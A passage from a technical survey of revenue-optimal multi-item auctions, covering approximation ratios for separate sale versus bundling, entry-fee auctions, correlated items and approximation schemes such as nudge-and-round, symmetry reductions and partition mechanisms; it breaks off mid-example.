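Babaioff and colleagues proved that for one additive buyer with independent item values, the better of selling the items separately and selling them all as one bundle earns at least a sixth of the optimal revenue.

### Why the ratio is at most 6

The proof uses a method introduced by Xinye Li and Andrew Yao, which treats rare high values and ordinary low values separately. Let rⱼ be the most that item j can earn on its own, and let r be the sum of the rⱼ, which is the most the items can earn when sold separately. A value is high if it exceeds r and low otherwise.

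1. **High values are rare.** A price of r for item j would earn r × Pr[value ≥ r], which is at most rⱼ. Item j therefore has a high value with probability at most rⱼ/r. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so on average at most one item has a high value.

2. **The optimal revenue is at most a high part plus a low part.** Suppose the seller learns for free which items have high values. This can't reduce her optimal revenue. She then earns at most the average total of the low values plus the most she could earn by selling only the high-value items. If she could earn more, a seller who had only the high-value items could run the same mechanism, make up the low values by drawing them from the prior, and pay the buyer in cash for each low-value item she wins. That seller would earn more than her own optimum, which is impossible.

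3. **The high part is at most 2r.** When k items have high values, the best mechanism for them earns at most k times the revenue from selling them separately. Once item j is known to have a high value, it can earn at most rⱼ divided by the probability of a high value. Averaged over all buyers, item j therefore contributes at most rⱼ times the average number of high-value items when j is among them. This number is at most 2, since it counts j and on average at most one other item. Adding up over the items gives 2r.

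4. **One of the two sales earns at least a quarter of the low part.** Let E be the average total value when every value is low. If E is at most 4r, separate sale earns at least E/4. Otherwise the total is fairly predictable. Item j adds at most 2rⱼr to its variance, because a value of x or more has probability at most rⱼ/x, so the standard deviation of the total is at most √2 × r, or about 35% of E. By Chebyshev's inequality, the total falls below 2E/5 with probability at most 25/72. A price of 2E/5 for everything therefore earns at least 2/5 × 47/72 × E, slightly more than E/4.

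The optimal revenue is at most 2r plus four times the revenue of the better sale, which is at most six times the revenue of the better sale.

In the example with three rare values, r is 3 and every positive value is high. In the example with 1,000 items, r is 1,000, every value is low, and E is 2,500. Because E is less than 4r, the proof relies on selling the items separately, even though bundling earns more. If the values kept doubling up to 128, E would be 4,500, and the proof would use the bundle.

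### From 6 to 2.5

Ma and Simchi-Levi (2015), in *Reaping the Benefits of Bundling under High Production Costs*, lowered the ratio to 5.2, where it stayed until autumn 2026. Giannakopoulos and Hahn report that a group at Google then used an AI system called Cogentic, which autonomously found a proof of a 3.52 ratio. Huang (2026), in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*, reached 2.645. Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved the current best ratio, 2.5, by showing that the optimal revenue is at most 7/6 of the revenue from separate sale plus 4/3 of the revenue from bundling.

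They split each value into two parts. The seller chooses a cap cⱼ for each item. With a cap of 3, a value of 5 has a capped part of 3 and an excess of 2. For any choice of caps, the optimal revenue is at most

Σⱼ max(rⱼ, average capped part of item j) + the average of (sum of the excesses − largest excess).

For two items worth 1 or 2 with equal chance, set both caps to 1. The first term is 1 + 1 = 2. The second term is 1/4, because only the quarter of buyers with an excess on both items contribute to it, and they contribute 1 each. The bound is therefore 9/4, which equals the optimal revenue. If the second item is worth 1 or 3 instead, the same caps give a bound of 2.75, while the optimum is 2.625. To prove the factor of 2.5 in general, Giannakopoulos and Hahn choose each cap so that the average capped part equals rⱼ. The first term is then the revenue from separate sale, and they bound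 the second using the revenue from both sales.

Huang's proof tracks a quantity w in any truthful mechanism, without splitting the values or using duality. Here w is the buyer's total value minus her gain, which equals her payment plus the value of what she doesn't get. If she has a 70% chance of getting an item and her value for it rises by 1, her gain rises by at least 0.7, so w rises by at most 0.3. So if w varies a lot between buyers, the mechanism must leave a lot of value unsold.

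This argument works best for regular items, whose virtual values never fall as the value rises. For these, Huang proves that the average unsold value is at least half the average difference in w between two random buyers. Subtracting this bound from the average of w shows that the mechanism earns at most the average of the smaller w of two random buyers. A second-price auction of the whole bundle between two such buyers earns at least this much, so with one extra bidder the seller can earn at least as much without knowing the prior as the optimal mechanism earns from one buyer. A bundle price for a single buyer earns at least half as much as the two-buyer auction, so bundling alone has ratio 2 for regular items, which is the best possible. For arbitrary independent items, Huang measures the variation of w by a form of entropy and finds that the optimal revenue is at most the revenue from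 separate sale plus π²/6 ≈ 1.645 times the revenue from bundling.

The better of selling every item separately and selling all items as one bundle guarantees a share of the optimal revenue that is between 40% and 46%, so a better analysis can improve the known guarantee only slightly. To see why the share can't be much higher, suppose one group of items earns 1 as a bundle and almost nothing when sold separately, and a second group earns 1 when sold separately and almost nothing as a bundle. Bundling only the first group earns 2, while selling everything separately or everything together earns barely more than 1. Aviad Rubinstein used this idea to show that the worst-case ratio of the optimum to the better sale's revenue is at least 2. Huang raised this bound to 2.11 with three bundles, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn raised it to 2.19 with a deterministic menu that doesn't simply divide the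 items into bundles. If all items have the same distribution, the better sale guarantees at least 46% of the optimum, and bundling alone guarantees 40%.

### Finding the prices

The best price for a single item is one of its K possible values, so an algorithm can find the best prices for all m items by checking mK candidates. Finding the exact best bundle price is #P-hard.

The proof of the ratio of 6 avoids this problem because it needs only r and E, which an algorithm can calculate by adding up one-item quantities. If E is at most 4r, the seller sells the items separately, and otherwise she charges 2E/5 for all of them together. This rule guarantees a sixth of the optimal revenue.

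The algorithm can find a nearly optimal bundle price by rounding values. To test a price p with accuracy ε, it rounds every value down to a multiple of εp/m, which lowers the total by less than εp. It then processes the items one at a time, tracking the probability of each possible rounded total up to p. There are about m/ε such totals, so with 20 items, ten values per item and ε = 1%, testing one price takes about 400,000 steps. If the seller charges (1 − ε)p, every buyer who would have paid p still buys. Testing prices 1% apart is enough, and that takes about 1,400 prices if the highest possible total is a million times the lowest. The resulting price earns about 98% of the best bundle revenue.

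### Several additive bidders

With several bidders, selling separately means running Myerson's auction for each item, and bundling means running it for the whole set. Babaioff and colleagues show that the better of these can fall short of the optimal revenue by a factor that grows like log m, even if the seller can divide the items into any fixed bundles. In their example there are m items and √m bidders. Each bidder has a positive value for an item with probability 1/√m, so she wants about √m items. Their total value to her is predictable, but the items she wants change from one auction to the next, so no fixed bundle reliably matches them.

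An entry fee solves this problem. Each bidder faces a price for each item equal to the highest bid of the others, and she must pay a fee before she can buy anything. Suppose the others' highest bids for three items are 1, 0 and 3, and her values are 4, 2 and 2. She would gain 3 on the first item and 2 on the second, so she accepts any fee up to 5. The seller knows the distribution of this gain and sets the fee in the same way as a bundle price. The fee and the prices depend only on the others' reports, so the auction is DSIC. With only one bidder, the item prices are zero and the fee is a price for the whole bundle.

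Yao proved in 2015 that the better of selling the items separately and running an auction with entry fees earns a constant fraction of the optimal BIC revenue. The ratio from this line of work was 69, and Cai, Devanur and Weinberg lowered it to 8 with their flow duality.

*Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation* (Bhawalkar, Mertzanidis and colleagues, 2024) gives a BIC auction that visits the bidders one at a time and has an approximation ratio of 2e/(e − 1) ≈ 3.16. The auction is built from an easier linear program, which requires each item to be sold at most once on average rather than at most once for every combination of reports. When the resulting promises to bidders conflict, a rounding rule keeps each one with a fixed probability. The ratio also holds if each bidder's values for different items are correlated, or if there are certain limits on which items a bidder can receive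 together. But the program has unknowns for every type, so it is too large when the priors are given item by item.

### Richer valuations

Cai and Zhao (2016), in *Simple Mechanisms for Subadditive Buyers via Duality*, extend the guarantees beyond additive and unit-demand bidders to three classes, each containing the previous one. A constrained additive bidder adds up her values but can use only certain sets of items, for example sets of at most three. An XOS bidder has several additive valuations and values each set at the highest total that any of them gives. A subadditive bidder never values two sets together at more than the sum of their separate values.

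Cai and Zhao use two mechanisms in which bidders arrive one at a time. In the first, each bidder faces her own item prices and may buy at most one item. In the second, all bidders face the same item prices, but each must pay a fee before buying anything, and the fee depends on who she is and which items are left. Both are DSIC because a bidder sees what is on offer before she decides.

| Bidders with independent items | Simple mechanism | Ratio |
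|---|---|---|
| One unit-demand | Item prices | 3 |
| One additive | Separate sale or one bundle | 2.5 |
| One constrained additive | At most one item at posted prices, or one bundle | 11 |
| One subadditive | At most one item at posted prices, or one bundle | 40 |
| Several additive | Separate sale or entry fees | 8 |
| Several unit-demand | Posted prices | 24 |
| Several constrained additive | Posted prices or entry fees | 70 |
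| Several XOS | Posted prices or entry fees | 268 |
| Several subadditive | Posted prices or entry fees | Grows like log m |

Dütting and colleagues later reduced the loss for subadditive bidders to a factor that grows like log log m.

For several XOS bidders, the proof of the 268 ratio shows that good prices and fees exist but gives no way to find them. Before 2022, polynomial-time algorithms were known only for additive and unit-demand bidders, or when all the bidders have the same distribution. Cai and colleagues closed this gap with an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, m and K and returns one of the two kinds of mechanism, with a constant ratio that they don't calculate.

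The main obstacle was the size of the reduced form, which lists each bidder's chance of winning each item for every complete type. The algorithm instead uses marginal reduced forms, which record, for each bidder, item and value, the probability that the bidder has this value for the item and wins it. With ten bidders, 20 items and ten values per item, that is 2,000 numbers instead of 2 × 10²². These numbers don't determine whether a bidder can gain by lying, since that depends on the whole type. The algorithm therefore maximises an upper bound on revenue, adapted from Cai and Zhao's proof.

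In that bound, the virtual values depend on the allocation, so a linear program can't handle it directly. Cai and colleagues therefore optimise over random combinations of allocations and dual variables. They also lack an efficient exact test for which marginal reduced forms are achievable, so they test membership in a smaller set that contains every achievable form scaled down by a constant. A rounding step then turns the solution into prices or fees.

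### Can a polynomial-time algorithm do better?

For arbitrary independent priors with many items, no polynomial-time algorithm is known to guarantee a larger share of the optimum than these simple mechanisms. For one unit-demand buyer, the scheme of Kothari, Mohan and colleagues does better, but it takes quasi-polynomial time. For one additive buyer, an algorithm that guarantees more than 46% cannot rely only on selling the items separately or as one bundle. A natural candidate is a partition mechanism, and Rubinstein's approximation scheme finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time. In the example with two groups of items, a partition mechanism earns nearly twice as much as either simple sale.

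On a particular prior, a simple sale often earns a much larger share of the optimal revenue than its worst-case ratio, and the seller can check this. The bound with caps depends only on the one-item distributions, so an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. For ten items, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, caps of 1 give an upper bound of about 14. Selling all ten as a bundle for 13 earns about 12.3, so the seller knows she gets at least 87% of the optimum, though the true share is 98%.

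### Correlated items

These guarantees for simple sales require a buyer's values for different items to be independent. If the values are correlated, neither selling the items separately nor bundling them guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimal revenue, even with one additive buyer and two items. The following example uses an idea from later work by Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan on correlated goods.

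The buyer either has one of 1,200 types, where type k occurs with probability 1,000⁻ᵏ, or values neither item. Type k values the two items at 1,000ᵏ × cos θ and 1,000ᵏ × sin θ, where the angle θ depends on k. Only types with 1,000ᵏ ≥ p can be willing to pay p for the first item, and their total probability is at most slightly more than 1/p. Selling either item alone therefore earns at most about 1, and selling only the bundle earns at most about 1.42. A menu with a price for each item and a price for the pair earns less than 3.5.

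But a menu of 1,200 lotteries earns 6. Lottery k gives the buyer the first item with probability ρ × cos θ and the second with probability ρ × sin θ, where θ is type k's angle. The types form 100 groups of 12, and the angles within each group are spread evenly from 0° to 90°. ρ increases by 1/200 from each group to the next and reaches 1 in the last group.

Type k values lottery k at least 1,000ᵏ/200 more than any earlier lottery, because lotteries from earlier groups have a smaller ρ and those from her own group favour the two items in different proportions from her values. The seller can therefore charge 1,000ᵏ/200 for lottery k. Later lotteries cost at least five times the most she could value them, so she buys lottery k. Each type contributes 1,000ᵏ/200 × 1,000⁻ᵏ = 1/200 to the average revenue, for a total of 6.

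With 10,000 groups of 112 types and a base larger than 1,000, the same construction earns 56, while selling the items separately still earns at most about 2. The gap between the two can be made arbitrarily large.

For two independent items, the optimal revenue is at most twice the revenue from selling them separately. The proof uses the same trick as step 2 above, where a seller without some of the items simulates the buyer's values for them. The simulated values must have the right distribution given the buyer's real values, which the seller doesn't know. With independent items, that distribution doesn't depend on the real values, so she can simulate without knowing them.

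Babaioff and colleagues prove that selling correlated items separately still earns at least a fraction of order 1/log m of the revenue from the best division into bundles. The optimal menu in the example is also easy to compute, because its type list has only 1,201 lines.

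## In which cases can an algorithm get arbitrarily close to the optimum?

Simple mechanisms guarantee a fixed share of the optimal revenue, and more computing time doesn't raise that share. To get within 1% of the optimum for every prior, an algorithm has to search menus with lotteries, which far outnumber simple mechanisms. For one buyer with independent values, a standard method finds a nearly optimal menu in time exponential in the number of items. Faster methods shrink the search by using a special feature of the prior or the buyer.

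### Rounding values and discounting prices

For a unit-demand buyer whose values lie between 0 and 1, the seller can choose a small ε, round every value down to a multiple of ε², and solve the linear program for the rounded prior. She then offers the resulting menu to the real buyer. Because the buyer's real values differ slightly from the rounded ones, the buyer may switch to a much cheaper entry that is almost equally attractive.

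Suppose the seller rounds values down to multiples of 0.01, and the menu offers item A at 0.10 and item B at 0.50. A buyer with rounded values of 0.50 for A and 0.90 for B gains 0.40 from either, and the seller expects her to buy B for 0.50. If her real value for A is 0.505, she prefers A and pays only 0.10. Discounting the whole menu by 10% fixes this because it lowers the price of B by 0.05 and the price of A by only 0.01. She then gains 0.45 from B and 0.415 from A, so she buys B.

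The same reasoning works for any menu. Rounding changes the buyer's value for an entry by at most ε², so at the original prices she could gain at most ε² by leaving the entry meant for her. Discounting every price by a fraction ε takes more off expensive entries than cheap ones. If she still switches to a cheaper entry, the original prices of the two entries differ by at most ε²/ε = ε. The seller therefore loses at most ε from switching, plus a fraction ε of the revenue from the discount.

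The same argument in the other direction shows that the best menu for the real prior, once discounted, earns almost as much from the rounded buyer. The best menu for the rounded prior earns at least that much, so the total loss is at most 4ε. Economists and computer scientists call this technique "nudge and round" and usually name it after Noam Nisan, who is credited with the first such argument.

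The rounded prior has about 1/ε² possible values per item, so it has about (1/ε²)ᵐ types for m items. With 20 items and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁴⁰ types. For an additive buyer, the rounding errors on different items can add up, so the grid has to be about m times finer. The running time doesn't depend on K, but it is still exponential in the number of items. Kothari and colleagues note that before their 2019 work, no faster method was available for items that all have different distributions.

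With several bidders, discounting the menus can make the auction infeasible, because bidders may choose some entries more often than the seller planned, and she may then promise the same item to two people. If she instead asks for rounded reports, the auction is only ε-BIC. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) shows how to turn any ε-BIC auction into an exactly BIC one with a revenue loss of order √ε when values are bounded. Each bidder competes with simulated bidders to have one of several simulated reports entered on her behalf. The entered reports still follow the prior, so the seller's promises remain feasible.

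### Identical items and interchangeable bidders

If all the items have the same distribution, the linear program needs far fewer types. The seller can shuffle the items' labels at random before running her best mechanism without changing her expected revenue, because the prior is the same under every labelling. Truth-telling is still best, because it was best under each labelling. In the shuffled mechanism, a buyer who swaps her values for two items also swaps her chances of getting them, so the seller needs only one menu entry for each collection of values, whatever their order.

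With 20 identical items and ten possible values, this reduces the number of types from 10²⁰ to 10,015,005. In general, with m items and K possible values, the number is at most (m + 1) to the power K − 1, which is polynomial in m if K is fixed.

There are still too many truthfulness constraints, because a buyer could report another type's values in any of m! orders. Daskalakis and Weinberg avoid checking every order by requiring that a buyer's chance of getting an item is never lower than her chance of getting one she values less. Suppose a buyer values three items at 5, 3 and 1, and an entry offers chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The chances are worth 6.2 to her in this order but only 3.4 in reverse. The best order always matches higher chances with higher values, so the program only has to compare types whose values are sorted.

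The method works for any constant number of bidders. With two bidders, 20 identical items and two possible values per item, there are 4²⁰, or about 10¹², combinations of reports. But each item falls into one of four groups, depending on how the two bidders value it, and only the sizes of the groups matter, which leaves 1,771 combinations. With many bidders from the same population and few items, the symmetry between bidders shrinks the program in the same way.

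Daskalakis and Weinberg combine this with rounding to obtain a PTAS for values between 0 and 1. Their auction is exactly BIC, and the running time doesn't depend on how many values the prior allows. For a constant number of items, the revenue loss is at most ε. For a constant number of bidders, each with her own distribution, it is at most ε times the largest number of items that any bidder wants. If each value comes from a fixed number of possibilities, no rounding is needed and the auction is exactly optimal.

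A bidder's values for the items can be correlated, as long as relabelling the items leaves the prior unchanged. Daskalakis and Weinberg give the example of a seller with equal numbers of caps for four baseball teams. Each bidder wants caps of one team only, so her values for the caps are strongly correlated. If the teams have equally many, equally keen fans, the prior is still symmetric, or nearly so.

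For an additive buyer, a loss of εm may be more than the optimal revenue, so the algorithm needs a loss proportional to the revenue. Kothari and colleagues therefore round each value down to a power of 1 − δ, for a small δ, instead of to a multiple of a fixed amount. Suppose no value exceeds the optimal revenue R, and δ is 0.1. For a unit-demand buyer, the seller can ignore values below R/100, which leaves about 44 levels whatever the number of items. For an additive buyer, the ignored values could add up, so with 1,000 items the seller must keep values down to R/100,000, which takes about 110 levels. Each further tenfold increase in the number of items adds about 22 levels.

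The number of levels is in the exponent of the running time. For one buyer and identical independent items, this gives a PTAS if the buyer is unit-demand and a QPTAS that runs in time m^O(ln m / ε¹²) if she is additive. Liu and colleagues proved that computing the exact optimum is #P-hard in the additive case.

### Values that average out

The total value of many items is often easy to predict, and a seller who can predict it can charge almost all of it. *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* (Cai and Huang, 2012) applies this idea to additive bidders whose value distributions have a monotone hazard rate, meaning that as a price rises, the chance that a buyer who accepts it would reject a slightly higher one never falls. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all qualify, and in such distributions high values are never more common than in an exponential distribution. For explicit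 lists of values, the paper instead assumes that the highest and lowest possible values of each item differ by at most a constant factor. The items may otherwise differ widely from each other.

Even under these conditions, the total may be hard to predict. If one item is worth between ½ and 1 and each of the others is worth at most 1/m², the total depends almost entirely on the first item. Cai and Huang prove that it is always possible to set aside a constant number of items so that the total value of the rest is very likely to be close to its average.

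With one buyer, the seller sells the two groups of items separately. The first group has a constant number of items, so she can find a nearly optimal menu for it by rounding. She sells the second group as a bundle at slightly less than its average value. The optimal revenue for all the items is at most the optimal revenue for the first group plus the average value of the second, by the same simulation argument that bounds the optimum for simple sales. The two sales together therefore earn almost the optimum.

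With a few bidders, each item in the second group goes to the bidder who values it most, but only if the total value of this allocation reaches a threshold. If the others couldn't reach the threshold without her, a bidder pays the threshold minus the value of what the others receive. Suppose the threshold is 100 and two bidders receive items worth 60 and 45 to them. The first pays 100 − 45 = 55 and the second pays 100 − 60 = 40, so the seller earns 95 of the total 105. Each bidder keeps 5, the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold. If the total is predictable and there are only a few bidders, the sum of these amounts is small.

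If there are many bidders from the same population, the seller can auction each item separately and doesn't need to predict a total. Cai and Huang show that, once the number of bidders exceeds a constant that depends on ε, a second-price auction with a suitable minimum price earns a 1 − ε fraction of the highest value for the item, and no auction can earn more than that value. Together, these methods give a PTAS for any number of additive bidders from one population and for a constant number of different bidders.

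### Reducing unbounded values to bounded ones

For general priors, values can be far larger than the optimal revenue, so rounding to multiples of a fixed amount is useless. In Hart and Nisan's example with rare values of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, the optimal revenue is about 3. Rescaling the values so that the largest is 1 reduces the optimal revenue to about 0.000003, and an error of 0.01 is thousands of times larger than that.

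Kothari and colleagues solve this problem with a polynomial-time reduction that replaces the prior with an "almost bounded" one, in which every rescaled value either lies between 0 and 1 or equals a single very large number. Given an algorithm that finds a menu within an additive error of order ε⁵ of the optimum for the new prior, the reduction produces a (1 − ε)-approximation for the original one. The reduction works for all subadditive buyers with independent items, including additive and unit-demand buyers.

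The proof first shows that buyers with very high values need only a few simple offers. Let R again be the optimal revenue. A seller who offers any single item at price t earns at most R, so she sells it with probability at most R/t. Very high values are therefore rare, and two at once are rarer still. Cases in which at least two items are worth more than about R/ε contribute only a fraction of order ε of the revenue.

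At most about a fraction ε³ of buyers pay more than R/ε³, and they almost always do so because they value a single item very highly. The other items together are worth about R/ε to such a buyer on average. The seller can remove the other items from these expensive menu entries and discount the whole menu by ε to keep buyers from switching. By the same reasoning as for rounding, the seller loses about (R/ε) × ε³/ε = εR.

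Each expensive entry now offers a chance of getting a single item. By Myerson's theory for one item, two such entries per item are enough, and one of them offers the item for certain. The best menu therefore has a cheap part, with prices up to R/ε³, and at most 2m expensive entries.

The two parts still affect each other. Suppose an item is worth 1,000,000 to one buyer in a million and very little to everyone else. Selling it on its own for 1,000,000 earns 1 on average. But if the cheap part includes a ticket that gives this item with probability 0.3, a high-value buyer would gain about 300,000 from the ticket, so the seller can charge only about 700,000 for the item and earns about 0.7 on average. The contribution from high values is the item's revenue on its own, multiplied by one minus the highest probability with which any cheap entry gives the item, here 1 − 0.3.

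Kothari and colleagues prove that the cheap part affects the expensive part only through this maximum probability. Let wⱼ be the most that item j can earn on its own from prices above a cap of about R/ε⁴. The new prior lowers every value above the cap to the cap. It also gives each item j a huge value W, the same for all items, with tiny probability wⱼ/W. The huge value therefore contributes wⱼ times the unused probability to the revenue, just as the original high values did.

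An algorithm can therefore work on the new prior without treating high values separately. The seller then removes all but one item from each expensive entry, adds an entry for each item that offers it for certain, and discounts the prices. If the menu for the new prior has C entries, the final menu has at most mC + m.

Moshe Babaioff, Yannai Gonczarowski and Noam Nisan had used similar steps in 2017 to prove that a finite menu is enough for a (1 − ε)-approximation with an additive buyer. Their cutoffs grew with a power of m. In the algorithms for bounded values, the ratio of the cap to R appears in the exponent of the running time, so cutoffs that grew this way would have prevented a quasi-polynomial running time. The reduction and rounding together give an algorithm for every subadditive buyer with independent items, but in general this algorithm's running time is at least exponential in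 m.

### Making a prior nearly symmetric

After the reduction, values are bounded, but every item may still have a different distribution. The symmetry method also works when the items fall into groups, with identical items within each group. With s groups and K possible values per item, the program's size is about m to the power Ks, so the method is useful only if s is much smaller than m. Kothari and colleagues show that, for a unit-demand buyer, one can always make s small enough by changing the prior slightly.

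The algorithm first rounds the values, leaving a number of levels that depends on ε but not on m. An item is then described by one probability for each level. The algorithm rounds each probability down to a power of 1 − δ, replaces probabilities below δ²/m² with 0, and assigns the removed probability to the value 0. This leaves about 2 ln(m/δ)/δ possible probabilities for each level. With c levels, the number of possible descriptions is at most this number to the power c, which grows only like a power of ln m. Items are in the same group if they have the same description and the same rounded wⱼ from the reduction. Including wⱼ multiplies the number of groups by about ln m.

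It isn't obvious that the menu for the new prior works for the old one. When δ = 0.01, rounding the probabilities can be thought of as resetting each of the buyer's values to 0 with a probability of up to 1%. With 1,000 items, at least one value is then almost certain to be reset, perhaps from the highest level. An argument therefore fails if it requires the real and altered buyers to have the same value for every item.

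But a unit-demand buyer needs only one item. Kothari and colleagues compare the two buyers only on the entries that they would choose. The real buyer's choice depends on her real values, and the coin flips that reset values are independent of it, so the item she gets is reset with probability at most 1%, regardless of how many other items are reset. The expected difference is at most δ times the largest ordinary value, plus a small amount for values whose probability was rounded to 0. In the other direction there is no loss, because the altered buyer never values an item more than the real one does.

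A discount of ε then turns the small expected difference into a small loss of revenue, as it did for rounded values. This requires δ to be of order ε² divided by the ratio of the largest ordinary value to R. The running time is m to the power (ln(m/ε))^(1/ε⁷), up to constants. This is quasi-polynomial for every fixed ε, so the algorithm is a QPTAS for one unit-demand buyer with independent item values from arbitrary distributions.

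The algorithm is impractical. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is about (ln m)^10,000,000, which is smaller than m only if m has more than 80 million digits. For fewer items, the exponential method has the better bound. Kothari and colleagues leave open whether a PTAS exists.

The menu can also be written compactly, as a quasi-polynomial number of basic entries that each represent all the entries obtained by exchanging items within a group. A buyer can find her favourite among these by sorting her values in each group and matching the highest values with the highest probabilities. For example, selling m items at a common price takes 2ᵐ ordinary entries but only m basic ones, one for each number of items.

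### Additive buyers with few values per item, and several bidders

For an additive buyer, the number of value levels grows like ln m, so there can be more possible descriptions than items. Sorting items into groups therefore doesn't help in general, but it does if each item has at most K possible values, for a constant K, even if those values differ completely between items. An item's description then consists of K values and K probabilities, so the number of groups is only about a power of ln m. Kothari and colleagues obtain a QPTAS whose running time is m to a power of order (ln(m/ε))^K.

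When an additive buyer has two possible values for each item, a seller can now find a menu that earns 99% of the optimal revenue in quasi-polynomial time. The first hardness proof used priors of this kind, and before 2019 no known approximation scheme for them ran in less than exponential time.

Chakarov and colleagues extend the QPTAS for a unit-demand buyer to several constant-demand bidders. Either the number of bidders or the number of items must be constant, but values may be unbounded. Their auction earns at least a 1 − ε fraction of the revenue of the best BIC auction, but it is only ε-BIC. The bound on how much revenue a seller gains by relaxing BIC to ε-BIC grows with the largest value H. When H is unbounded, this bound therefore gives no general way to make the auction exactly BIC while losing little revenue.

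The new scheme is a greater advance for a constant number of bidders and many items than for a constant number of items. When the number of items is constant and the prior is given explicitly item by item, the methods for type lists already run in polynomial time, so the main gain is that the new scheme can also handle priors with too many values to list.

### Competing with the best item prices

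The benchmark for all the schemes so far is the revenue of the best mechanism of any kind. Other schemes search only among mechanisms of a simple form and come arbitrarily close to the best of those. One example is pricing each item separately for a unit-demand buyer, where finding the exact best prices is NP-hard.

Rounding is difficult here because a small change in a value can make the buyer switch from an expensive item to a cheap one. In 2011, Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis dealt with this by rounding values and prices, then enumerating all the possible distributions of the buyer's gain. For bounded values, this finds prices whose revenue is within an additive ε of the optimum in polynomial time. It finds a (1 − ε)-approximation in polynomial time if the distributions have a monotone hazard rate, and in quasi-polynomial time if they are regular, meaning that virtual values never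 fall as values rise.

Bowers, Garbea and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment*, found a PTAS for both explicit lists of values and unbounded regular distributions. They prove that near-ties matter little under the best prices, because the seller earns most of her revenue when the buyer's gain is high. The fraction q of cases in which the buyer gains least contributes at most 2q of the revenue, so the lowest 10% of cases contribute at most 20%.

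The algorithm divides the buyer's possible gains into M ranges, each with a probability of about 1/M. In the highest ranges, two items rarely offer a similar gain. For example, the probability that two given items both fall into the top range is at most 1/M². The algorithm can therefore estimate the probability that the buyer's best gain lies in such a range by adding the probabilities for the individual items, which makes the prices much easier to optimise. In the lowest ranges, several items often compete and the estimates are poor, but little revenue depends on them. The total loss is a fraction of order log(M)/M, and the running time is polynomial for any fixed M.

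### Competing with the best division into bundles

*On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Simple Mechanisms* (Rubinstein, 2015) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal partition mechanism for an additive buyer. A partition mechanism splits the items into bundles and sets one price for each. Suppose two items are each worth 1 or 2 with equal chance, and two others are each worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1, all independently. The best partition sells the first two together for 3 and the last two together for 11. Its expected revenue is 9/4 + 11 × 0.19 = 4.34, compared with 4 for selling the items separately.

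There are exponentially many ways to divide m items into bundles, but Rubinstein proves that a nearly optimal partition needs only a constant number of bundles with more than one item. If a bundle rarely sells at its best price, the buyer usually has a high value for just one item in it, so selling its items separately earns almost as much. The remaining bundles sell with at least a constant probability. If their prices are far apart, the seller loses little by ignoring the cheap ones. If their prices are close together, the values of many bundles average out, and the seller can earn nearly as much with fewer bundles.

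The algorithm then sorts the items into about log m classes and treats the items in each class as interchangeable. Up to approximation, there are only a constant number c of ways to divide each class among the bundles, so there are about c^(log m) combinations in total. This is a power of m, so the algorithm can try them all.

Rubinstein also shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a (1 − ε)-approximation to the best partition in time polynomial in both m and 1/ε. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of covering a set of objects with non-overlapping triples from a given list. Each object becomes an item whose possible values are 1 and one large number π for each listed triple that contains the object. The item's value is at least π with probability 1/π, so selling it alone at any of these prices gives an expected revenue of exactly 1.

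Three items that form a listed triple earn slightly more as a bundle than separately. At π = 100, a bundle priced at 102 sells if at least one of the three items is worth 100 or more, so it earns 102 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 3.03. Pairs from a triple gain less per item, and bundles that don't fit inside a triple gain nothing. The best partition therefore reaches the highest possible revenue only if some of the listed triples together cover every item exactly once. Because π grows only polynomially with the length of the list, the revenue lost when no such cover exists is a 1/poly(m) fraction of the total, and an algorithm with running time polynomial in 1/ε would detect it.

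The hardness proofs for the unrestricted optimum don't have this property, because they rely on exponentially small differences in revenue. But Rubinstein's result applies only to sellers who use partition mechanisms. A seller who can use any menu might earn as much without solving the covering problem. Even the best partition can earn less than the best menu, as in the earlier example of two items worth 0, 1 or 2 each.

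The table lists the approximation schemes with their benchmarks. With many items, none of the stated running times is polynomial in both m and 1/ε. With one buyer, every menu is exactly truthful.

| Setting | Benchmark | Running time | Truthfulness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit-demand buyer, identical items | Best mechanism | PTAS | Exact | Kothari and colleagues |
| One unit-demand buyer, any independent items | Best mechanism | QPTAS | Exact | Kothari and colleagues |
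| One additive buyer, identical items | Best mechanism | QPTAS | Exact | Kothari and colleagues |
| One additive buyer, constantly many values per item | Best mechanism | QPTAS | Exact | Kothari and colleagues |
| Constantly many items, bidders from one population, bounded values | Best BIC mechanism, additive loss ε | Polynomial for fixed ε | BIC | Daskalakis and Weinberg |
| Constantly many bidders, symmetric items, bounded values | Best BIC mechanism, additive loss ε × largest demand | Polynomial for fixed ε | BIC | Daskalakis and Weinberg |
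| Additive bidders from one population, or constantly many of them; monotone hazard rates | Best BIC mechanism | PTAS | BIC | Cai and Huang |
| Constant-demand bidders, n or m constant | Best BIC mechanism | QPTAS | ε-BIC | Chakarov and colleagues |
| One unit-demand buyer | Best item prices | PTAS | Exact | Bowers and colleagues |
| One additive buyer | Best partition into bundles | PTAS | Exact | Rubinstein |

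## Why do additive bidders with many different items resist these methods?

In 2019, Kothari and colleagues knew of no algorithm that reaches a (1 − ε)-approximation in less than exponential time for one additive buyer and many independent items with different distributions, and of no proof that rules one out. Later results have made progress on this question but have not settled it. Chakarov and colleagues covered bidders who want a constant number of items, but an additive buyer may want all m. The simple sales guarantee only 40% of the optimal revenue, even after the improvement by Giannakopoulos and Hahn.

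As of autumn 2026, the auction literature seems to contain neither a scheme for different items nor a proof ruling one out. That could change quickly. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once on October 6, 2026 and withdrew three the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (新智元, 2026). A result of this kind could exist for some time before auction theorists notice it.

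### A prior that defeats the known methods

Kothari and colleagues built a prior to show where progress stops. It has an adjustable parameter, and with the parameter at 1/9 and with 1,000 items it looks like this:

- Each item has one rare high value. For 500 items it is 1, with probability 1/9,000. For the other 500 it is ½, with probability 1/4,500.
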